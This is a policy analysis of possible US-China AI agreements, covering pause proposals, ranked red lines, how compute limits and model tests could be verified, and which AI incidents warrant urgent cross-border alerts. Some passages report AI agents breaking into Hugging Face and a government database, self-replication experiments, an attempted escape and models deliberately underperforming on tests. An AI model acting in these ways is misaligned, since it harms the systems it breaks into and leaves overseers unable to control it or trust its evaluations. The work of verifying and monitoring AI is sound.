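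An end date makes a prohibition easier to accept, because no government has to give up advanced AI forever. But Finke warns that companies could spend the last months before that date getting ready to race. A government that dislikes the proposed conditions could also refuse to accept them and wait for the agreement to expire.

Countries could also withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long, and members should have time to respond if an outsider builds one. Four months is less reassuring if the country leaving is China or the United States. Finke assumes that neither would face much material punishment for breaking the agreement and that both would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Fear of a damaged reputation may be enough to stop a state from breaking a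 minor trade rule, but the damage is a small loss compared with the gain from a decisive lead.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a later pause. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In Gan's example, cooperation would last about 19 months, or about 25 if both countries also committed to verified safety research. This suggests that a five-year pause would fail without cheaper monitoring or other help.

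### The dispute over what to ask for

McGuire eventually wants limits on both American and Chinese AI, but thinks an effective agreement is impossible now. In his view, China would not accept limits that stopped it from catching up, and nobody could verify its compliance if it did. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States. He proposed tightening export controls until the gap reached 18 or 24 months, while holding talks only on safety. China would then have more to fear from unrestricted American AI, and more reason to accept limits on everyone.

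Gan's model partly supports this. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But McGuire says little about why Washington would accept limits once it was two years ahead. Chinese officials might also reasonably expect the pressure to continue after they signed. Goldstein and Salib also want Washington to apply pressure, through what they call "the threat of throttling", but they want it to produce a mutual deal on the pace of AI development.

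Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the official talks should not seek arms control. They want experts to compare how they test and secure models, and neither side to make its precautions depend on concessions from the other. They take this idea from Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), which calls it "AI safety in parallel". They interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the same way. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce it, but each country would have kept humans in control anyway.

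They criticize McGuire for treating the new dialogue as a negotiation over limits, which is a little unfair, because he wrote that Trump should not seek an agreement in Beijing. Their real disagreement with him is about what to do in the meantime. Parallel action needs no inspectors and could begin immediately. It works for precautions that each state would want even if its rival did nothing, that is, when g is zero or negative. It cannot make a state give up something valuable, but it could prepare for a later agreement if the exchanges convinced officials that the dangers were real.

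Singer opposes any "chips for safety" deal with China and calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. The incentive model supports his position on chips, because the United States would give China chips that make a secret breach faster, in exchange for a promise it could not check. The Montreal Protocol's payments to poorer countries did not have this problem, since money for safer refrigerators does not help a country cheat.

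Singer is more hopeful about a narrow discussion of extreme risks. He reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. If both countries' researchers see the same dangers in their own tests, neither government has to rely on its rival's claims about them.

Other governments might try to act without the United States and China. Horowitz's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* says the two countries were less engaged at a recent summit on military AI, and that middle powers may have to lead or accept a future without guardrails. A coalition could agree on red lines, refuse to trade in AI chips and services with countries that cross them, and gradually increase the penalties.

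Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and that no group of middle powers could match such sums. Such a coalition doesn't have to outspend the United States to put pressure on it, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and the Netherlands makes machines that the chip factories need. The harder problem is that these governments depend on the great powers for trade or protection. A superpower that expected to win a permanent advantage might also accept several years of sanctions to get it. For now, a coalition seems better suited to setting rules for its own markets than to stopping an American or Chinese project.

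### Which red lines come closest

Different red lines satisfy different premises. This is a rough ranking, from the most acceptable to the least:

| Red line | Shared harm | Clear definition | Cheap to give up | Detectable | Enough states likely to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| No release of models that greatly help people make biological weapons | Yes | Partly | For most states | After release | Probably |
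| No unauthorized self-replication or hacking by AI systems | Mostly | Mostly | Not for spy agencies | Sometimes | Partly |
| No training above a set scale, or no AI research without human decisions | Disputed | Partly | No | Partly | Only if the United States and China lead |
| No major military operation without a human decision | Partly | No | No | Hardly | In vague terms |

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons comes first because leaders have little reason to hand over that decision. It can last with almost no verification, since a state would gain little or nothing by breaking it and might even lose. For the same reason, the ban would change little. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", and that the United States and China would not give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

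A rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons would do more. It would mainly restrain people whom both governments fear, and anyone can test a model once its weights are published. But by then it is too late to recall it, so states would also have to require tests before release. China would give up more than the United States, because its companies rely heavily on open weights. Beijing would find a rule limited to biological weapons easier to accept than general pressure against open models, which MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see as an attack on its competitiveness.

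Governments would probably accept a ban on AI systems that copy themselves or break into computers without anyone's authorization. They would be much less willing to stop their own intelligence services from deliberately using similar systems. An agreement that covered only accidents and criminals would be easier to keep, though an intelligence service could try to pass off an attack as an accident.

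The limit on conventional military operations ranks last because it does badly on almost every premise. Trump and Xi may have agreed on something like it in Shenzhen, but that version is probably acceptable because it is vague. An exact rule would force generals to give up speed without knowing whether the other side had done the same.

Limits on training and automated research address the worst danger, and inspectors could at least look for large data centers. These limits rank low because they would require the leading states to give up what those states most want. Their rank could change faster than the others. A serious accident, or convincing evidence that developers could not control their next models, would make winning the race look less valuable and might persuade both governments to accept limits they now reject.

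## How compliance with a red line could be checked

Checking whether a state is keeping an agreement takes five steps. The state declares what it has, such as its large data centers. The other parties check whether the declaration looks complete. Inspectors test whether the declared activity complies with the rule. If there is a discrepancy, they investigate, and if they find a violation, the other parties respond. A failure at one step can make the rest useless. Thorough tests of declared data centers will not reveal one that is missing from the list, and finding a violation changes little if nobody responds to it.

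### Who decides to launch

Observation can't show whether a state is complying with a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Two command bunkers could each have an officer at a console. In one, missiles launch only if the officer gives an order. In the other, software launches them unless the officer cancels within 60 seconds. A satellite can't tell the bunkers apart, and neither could a visitor standing inside. The difference may be a few lines of code, which technicians could change after the visitor leaves.

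Inspectors would have to examine the code and the wiring. This would show them how to jam the system or send it a false order, so no nuclear power is likely to let them in. Finding nothing in one bunker would not prove that there was no secret second system elsewhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this an "asymmetric burden of proof". They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They were thinking mainly of mobile devices such as drones, but governments guard their nuclear command systems at least as closely.

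Governments could still offer partial evidence. They could publish their doctrine, as the Pentagon did in 2022, so that their own officers and legislators can hold them to it. They could describe exercises in which officers receive a false warning from an AI system and have to question it before anyone acts. They could also tell each other who must confirm a warning, and what happens if communications fail, without describing the equipment. A government could fake all of this, but lying consistently for years is difficult, and a spy or defector might expose the lie.

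### Counting chips

Limits on AI development are easier to check because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips. New chips are the simplest to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and three companies make the memory those chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data center, although China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that this would work even if an agreement set a very low limit on computing power.

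Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Public information ties 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but researchers have located the data centers for only about 15 percent, partly because they looked only for the largest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that around a million chips will remain unaccounted for after further work. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and thinks the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the group's proposed deal.

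Smuggling can make chip counts wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In one case, reporters found that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the cloud company's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China.

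These chips would also make an honest declaration awkward for China, which would have to list hardware that the United States says should never have arrived. The list might also help American prosecutors find the sellers. An amnesty for declared chips would remove one reason to hide them.

### How much a miscount could hide

Epoch AI puts its central smuggling estimate at about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose that inspectors overlook 1 percent, or 220,000, and that one government secretly controls them all. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that an H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 calculations a second and averages 40 percent of that during training. In 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, the hidden chips could perform

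220,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 calculations.

The table also gives results for a 740-day run. Parshall estimates that this is the longest run worth starting under a strict agreement, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one.

| Share of chips overlooked | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 100 days | Largest run in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|
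| 0.1% | 22,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| 1.5% (the AI Futures Project's estimate) | 330,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| 3% (as many as smugglers took to China) | 660,000 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^28 |

With a 1 percent error, the hidden project would take about an hour and a half to pass the limit of 10^24 calculations in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. In 100 days, it could use more than 350 times as much computing as DeepSeek-R1 took.

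These are upper limits. Overlooked chips would mostly be spread among unconnected owners, and a government that gathered 220,000 of them would need about 350 megawatts to run and cool them. It would then have about an eighth of the computing power that OpenAI alone had in 2025, which was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A secret project of that size would matter little while companies were racing, but it could take the lead if everyone else had stopped.

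### Looking for hidden data centers

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, where a row of cooling towers looks out of place. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image classifier described in *How to Catch a GPU* found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. A government that tried might hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

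Electricity use can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with cooling use as much power as 20 American households, day and night. Utilities have caught thieves who used about that much. At the peak, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at some 4,000 sites. The utility compared the electricity entering each area with what its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

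A careful cheat would put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, where their electricity use would be hard to notice. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips this way. A run of 10^26 calculations would need about 130 such sites. Random inspections of fewer than 3,000 sites a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years. This is feasible, since the US workplace safety agency already makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

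Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. A cheat needs only 13 sites for a run of 10^25 calculations, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. At the treaty draft's limit of 10^24, two sites would be enough, and by the same reasoning inspectors would need to make roughly 90,000 visits a year.

Parshall also assumes that inspectors always notice the chips when they visit and that they can trust the electricity data. Trusting the data is reasonable when a government is policing its own companies, but not when the government itself is the suspect, because it could order the utility to alter the records.

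### Inside a declared data center

Physical inspection of known sites is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", but reports that the strictest audits, which would combine surprise visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous checks for deception, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video tours as an alternative to some visits, with an auditor directing the camera to find particular chips. It suggests testing such methods on exported chips first, so that they are ready if governments later agree on broader limits.

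A tour shows that the chips are present, but not what they are computing. An operator could claim to be serving customers while training a forbidden model. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to keep honest records:

1. Simple devices on the network cables record the data going into and out of the AI servers.
2. The devices turn each record into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record but does not reveal what is in it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.
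3. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The operator puts the matching records into a sealed computer system on the site, which runs those jobs again and checks that the results agree.
4. The system releases only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the job was permitted.

The operator cannot know in advance which jobs inspectors will pick, so a large secret run would be risky even if inspectors checked only a tiny share of jobs. But Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is also preliminary, and offers only a schematic design for a device that would record all traffic between a data center and the outside world.

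The electric current a chip draws varies with the work it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of this current on an Nvidia H200 to check whether the chip was doing the work its operator had declared. Inspectors would need the method to work across thousands of chips, with an operator trying to fool it.

### Testing a model without taking it

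Verification of red lines on AI capabilities mostly fails at the testing stage. The easiest arrangement is parallel testing, in which each country's institute runs the same tests on its own companies' models and the institutes compare results. Nobody has to share model weights, but each country has to trust the other's report.

In joint testing, one country's experts would question the other country's model themselves. They could do this online while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. But they couldn't be sure which model was answering, because the developer could connect them to a weaker one. The developer could give them a hash of the weights before the test, but this would work only if the experts could confirm that both the model they tested and the one the developer later used matched it.

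To run one country's test questions on the other's model, the two countries need a computer that neither can secretly control. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both countries have checked. It would load the model and the questions, and release only the agreed results. Protecting the questions matters too, because a rival could learn what the testers know from a good test of biological weapons knowledge. *Summary* (2026), an informal guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists certified model evaluations as one of three main goals for verification, along with tracking chips and checking that the chips are not used for large-scale training.

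Tests run in a secure building could still be unreliable, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and a developer could train one to do badly on purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors could prove that a model scored below an agreed level without knowing whether that level is safe.

Checks before release can do nothing once a developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them, because anyone with the weights can copy and retrain the model. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in the replication experiments, has about 27 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 27 gigabytes and fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. Satellites and power meters will not find one chip, so governments can only watch for what people do with the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

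### What exists and what it might cost

| Method | State in late 2026 | Estimated time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and physical inspections | Ready, but weak against small hidden sites | Thousands of visits a year or more |
| Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers | Ready, with unknown effectiveness | Little preparation |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Possible with physical inspections | Mainly a matter of political will |
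| Measuring chips' electric current | Prototype | No estimate |
| Recording network traffic and rerunning random jobs | Design | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, ideally under 1% |
| Tracking and monitoring built securely into chips | Partly developed | At least two years, by a 2025 estimate |
| A data center that both countries trust | Idea | A few years of serious work |

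Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends physical inspection until secure chips are available. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

Supporters of the AI Futures Project's plan expect faster progress. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology one to two years away, though its author has also recommended grants to groups building it. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. If they are right, money is a minor obstacle. The time estimate is more doubtful, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that determined states could probably evade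 the technical methods until engineers have built them and others have tried to break them.

### From suspicion to response

A record that fails to match its hash might mean that someone cheated, or that a cosmic ray flipped one bit in a computer's memory. Cankaya points out that excusing every mismatch as a malfunction would give cheats a ready excuse, while treating every mismatch as cheating would destroy the agreement through false alarms. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends with a clear finding.

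The best evidence may come from workers. Parshall estimates that repairs at 130 hidden sites would keep one or two technicians busy full time, and electricians and factory staff might also notice the equipment. Any of them could report it, but a worker who exposes a state secret may go to prison, and an international promise of protection does little for someone who cannot leave the country.

The parties could respond to a violation with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. Finke also describes a stronger proposal, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI data centers and can halt a violator's work by withholding them. This would be much faster than sanctions, but it would also let a rival shut down the data centers in a crisis. A government that relied on AI for its defense would be reckless to accept it.

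### Inspection and secrecy

The main objection to inspection is that it exposes secrets. A data center may hold a company's model weights, its customers' private messages and military work, and inspectors from a rival country would have strong reasons to steal them. Harack and colleagues call this tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

Most of the proposed solutions try to limit what inspectors can see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive sites, so that a visit reveals nothing about a nearby base. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Each side checks the results on hardware it made itself, so neither has to trust the other's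 chips. The inspectors come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

These answers protect weights better than ideas. Leaking a very large model at a few hundred characters a second would take centuries, but the key idea behind a better training method might fit on one page. Some disclosure is also unavoidable, since a rival would learn from a full declaration of chips how much computing power a country has and where to attack in a war. A government has to decide whether that is worse than not knowing what its rival is building. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at missile bases only after decades of arms control.

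### Which lines governments could check

Governments can already check fairly well for violations of the ban on publishing models that greatly help people make biological weapons, because any violation would be public. They could also detect a very large training run in a data center that nobody had tried to hide.

Within a few years, states might be able to verify limits on training at declared sites and test unpublished models without seeing the weights. That depends on somebody paying for the work now and on where states set the limit. A limit of 10^26 calculations would be far easier to police than one of 10^24, but this advantage would not last. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a dangerous model that takes 10^26 calculations today will take 10^25 in about two years. In Parshall's example, inspectors would then need about nine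 times as many visits to catch it.

For other red lines, states would mostly have to trust each other to comply. These include human control of nuclear launches and military operations, a ban on secret state hacking with autonomous AI, and a rule that people must make the main decisions in AI research. A laboratory could fake compliance with the research rule by letting a model write the required reasons for those decisions. Trust may be enough for nuclear launches, because leaders have little wish to cheat, but it is a poor basis for limits on automated research, where cheating could bring the largest gains.

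## Which AI events another country needs to hear about quickly

Better inspections would not prevent accidents, thefts or attacks by people outside any agreement. Another government needs to hear about only a few of these events, but it needs to hear within hours. The United States and China have not said publicly which events these are. In September 2026, Bessent proposed alerts for incidents affecting national security but did not explain how they would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, Amodei asked the Security Council for a notification system for AI incidents significant to global security, Xinhua reported.

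Neither description would help a duty officer decide whether to alert another country. For example, if spies used AI to steal the plans for a fighter jet, the theft would affect national security, but no government would call its rival about it.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of IAPS define an AI incident more precisely, as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose answers gradually get worse. But the definition mainly identifies emergencies, and an emergency in one country may not concern any other.

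### Four tests

An AI incident seems worth an urgent message to another country if it passes four tests:

1. **Harm.** It has killed people, disrupted essential services or caused very large losses, or it soon could.
2. **Reach.** The harm could cross a border, or another government could mistake the event for an attack.
3. **Speed.** The harm would get much worse before the news arrived by ordinary means, such as a diplomatic cable or a press report.
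4. **Use.** The recipient can do something with the warning, such as disconnecting a server or deciding not to retaliate.

A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in 40 countries meets the criteria for harm and reach, but regulators can deal with it during normal working hours. An AI system that shuts down one city's water supply doesn't meet the criterion for reach unless other countries use the same system, in which case their engineers would want to know the same day.

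| Event | Notify another country urgently? |
|---|---|
| Criminal or terrorist misuse | Only if the attackers or their methods could reach the other country |
| Stolen model | Yes, if the model is dangerous and the thief is probably not the recipient |
| Malfunction that looks like an attack | Yes, even if the damage is small |
| Loss of control | Yes, once the system gets outside its developer's computers |
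| Dangerous capability found in testing | Usually not; regular talks are fast enough |
| Vulnerability discovered by AI | Only if someone is exploiting it or soon could |

Most criminal misuse is a matter for the police. A case becomes urgent when, for example, a group has used a model to make a pathogen, or is breaking into hospitals by a method that would work just as well abroad. A country that is warned can screen orders for synthetic DNA or fix the vulnerability. Karson and Koh would keep attribution and intelligence out of the channel, so a warning would describe what an attack does but not who is behind it. This makes it easier to send a warning without exposing an informant, but the police in the other country may need to know who the attackers are.

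News of a stolen model is urgent because nobody can recall the copies. The recipient could ask its cloud companies to look for the model and prepare its hospitals and banks for the attacks it makes possible. But the victim may suspect the recipient of the theft. Lim and Kok report that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. A government that makes such accusations will not quickly tell Beijing that a model is missing, even though copying output is different from stealing weights. Karson and Koh cover only theft by third parties, but in the first few hours the victim often can't tell who the thief is. A more practical trigger for a warning would be evidence that criminals have the weights or that someone has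 posted them online.

The strongest case for an emergency channel is an AI malfunction that looks like an attack. It might crash only one server, and the other country may be unable to repair anything, but that country can still choose not to retaliate. The message has to arrive before it decides how to respond. According to Karson and Koh, the existing telephone line between the two countries' defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

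Loss of control often produces the same confusion. In July, 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database. In both cases the victim needed to know whose system it was and how to stop it. If a system misbehaves but never leaves its developer's network, no foreign government needs an urgent message. Both governments have reason to want loss of control covered. AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

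A dangerous capability found in testing has not yet harmed anyone, so it falls outside Karson and Koh's definition. If a developer discovers in March that its model can hack into banks, and does not plan to release it until June, there is time to discuss it at an ordinary meeting. Warning other countries becomes urgent if someone steals the model or if the developer has already published the weights.

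Vulnerabilities are the hardest to classify because their urgency depends on how long the repair takes. If engineers can fix a flaw in a day, the finder can tell them privately and then publish the fix for everyone, but if the fix takes years, whoever hears about the flaw first has that long to exploit it.

### From the laboratory to a foreign government

A warning to another country takes several steps. Someone has to notice the event, and the developer has to establish that its model was responsible. The developer then tells a government office, which may need permission from other parts of the government before anyone contacts a foreign one. Each step takes time, but the law sets a deadline only for the developer's report to its government.

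| Place | Who must report | Deadline | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Duty applied from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
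| California | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Took effect January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| China | Operators of computer networks, to regulators, the police or the provincial cyberspace office | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Took effect November 1, 2025 |

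The Chinese rules require the fastest reporting, but they cover an AI incident only if it is also a cybersecurity incident above a certain severity. They would apply if an AI agent shut down a power company's network, but probably not if a laboratory noticed that its model had tried and failed to escape. Karson and Koh point out that China's national emergency plan does list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but they still consider reporting underdeveloped in both countries.

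Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, so a similar event might not have to be reported unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The EU's code of practice treats the theft of weights as a serious breach even if nobody has used them yet.

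California and New York also collect reports for their own state offices. California's office may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. Suppose a model escapes on the first of the month and hurts nobody at first. If the developer uses all 15 days and officials then ask for a call on the defense line, which takes another two days, Beijing might not hear until the 18th. In China, a network operator that suffered comparable damage would have to report it the same afternoon. Beijing could therefore accuse Washington of concealing an incident that Washington did not yet know about.

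These are legal deadlines, and a frightened company may call within minutes. Major American laboratories already know whom to call because they have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office. The longer delay may come before any deadline starts. Under the EU's code, the clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its model was involved. Anthropic took about seven months to find one case in which Claude had reached a real system during a hacking test, and a shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay.

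### False alarms

Suppose that a government office receives 1,000 reports of AI incidents in a year, and 5 are real emergencies. It screens them with a method that catches 90 percent of the emergencies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The chance that any one alert is real is

(0.90 × 5) / (0.90 × 5 + 0.05 × 995) = 4.5 / 54.25 ≈ 8%.

The office therefore sends about 54 alerts, roughly one a week, and only 4 or 5 are for real emergencies. The screen is quite accurate, but harmless reports outnumber emergencies 199 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

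A foreign duty officer would see only the alerts. There is about an 18 percent chance that the first 20 would all be false, and by then most people would have stopped responding to them. A rival also has reasons for suspicion that a domestic agency doesn't, since it may wonder whether the sender wants it to shut down a healthy network or is watching how it reacts.

| Method | Alerts | Real emergencies among them | Share of alerts that are real |
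|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 54 | 4.5 | 8% |
| Same screen, wrongly flagging only 1% | 14 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Original screen, then a second check equally good | 6.5 | 4.05 | 62% |

A second check helps most, but it takes time and increases the number of missed emergencies. The calculation also assumes that errors in the two checks are independent, which is optimistic because misleading evidence from an AI system could easily cause errors in both.

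Graded alert levels let the sender pass on early information without claiming to be sure of it:

| Level | What the sender knows | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An unconfirmed report may pass the four tests | Check its own systems |
| Warning | A second team has confirmed the event | Protect exposed systems and say what it is seeing |
| Emergency | Harm is under way, or the event could pass for an attack | Act immediately, and hold back retaliation while the two sides talk |

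In the example, the office would send 54 notices and upgrade six or seven of them to warnings. An 8 percent chance of being right is enough for a notice, because checking some logs is worthwhile whenever the loss it could prevent is more than 12 times its cost. That chance is too low to justify disconnecting a power grid. Karson and Koh also propose three tiers, drawing on an industry group's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

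A government should report a malfunction that could be mistaken for an attack straight to the highest level, because the other side might decide to retaliate before a second check is finished. But a government could also launch a real attack and call it an accident to delay the response, so the recipient should be willing to wait briefly for evidence without lowering its defenses.

Incident levels work only if everyone on the sending side uses the same ones. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need protocols for classifying incidents. In December 2026, American agencies showed why these were necessary.

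### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every country that uses the same methods. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that were designed to resist quantum computers and do not have these weaknesses.

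The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, but news reports make it possible to reconstruct part of the order in which people found out.

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI | AI was advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption |
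| By December 2 | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Enough for its chief executive to call it "a big deal" |
| By December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was new and valid, and affected algorithms in use |
| December 2 | The public | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography |
| December 5 | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses |

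*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios account of the summer talks between AI laboratories and the NSA. Google took part to a lesser extent than the others. The laboratories had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA then asked them to pause. Anthropic's cryptography work has been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. OpenAI also paused.

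Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, told journalists that the agency heard about the encryption threat from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) does not give the date, so it is unclear whether the agency heard before or after Cloudflare. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," but added that he could not yet give all the details (Robinson, in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*).

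There is no public evidence that Washington warned Beijing, through the channel agreed in September or in any other way. Anthropic and OpenAI mention telling only the US government, and published accounts mention a private briefing for only one foreign government, Britain's. The Chinese state news agency seems to have relied on the NSA's website. Its report, as carried in Yicai's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), noted that the American statements did not identify the affected systems or the companies. Washington may have warned Beijing secretly, and it may also have warned allies other than Britain.

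The public warnings on December 2 differed in urgency. In a joint statement, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice the same day, the NSA warned of a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods.

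These statements can all be true, since a threat can be severe without being immediate. But many readers were alarmed, and Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts were urging calm on December 3. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell to a two-year low. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. An alert level should therefore show separately how bad the harm could be and how soon it could arrive. The weaknesses pass three of the four tests (harm, reach and use) but fail the test of speed, because no attack was under way. The weaknesses warranted a notice with a high severity rating and a deadline in months.

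### When a warning also helps a rival

The United States had good reasons not to brief China. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, the governments that would learn the most from a warning are also the most able to use it for an attack. Constantin reports that American intelligence officials already feared China would steal the laboratories' work for that purpose.

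A country that sends a warning faces the disclosure dilemma. The details that let a rival repair its own systems may also show it how to break into the sender's, and the warning reveals what the sender's AI can do. With ordinary software, the sender can reduce the first danger by fixing its own computers before it tells anyone, but cryptography takes too long to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, while Britain's most important systems have until the end of 2030. Upgrades also cannot protect messages that have already been copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted messages now to read later, in remarks reported by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

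Staying silent is also risky, because China might find the weakness on its own. The United States would then have given up whatever goodwill a warning could earn and protected nothing. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report that credits Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese security standards. These were experimental designs, which are much easier targets than methods that have survived decades of attacks. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such work.

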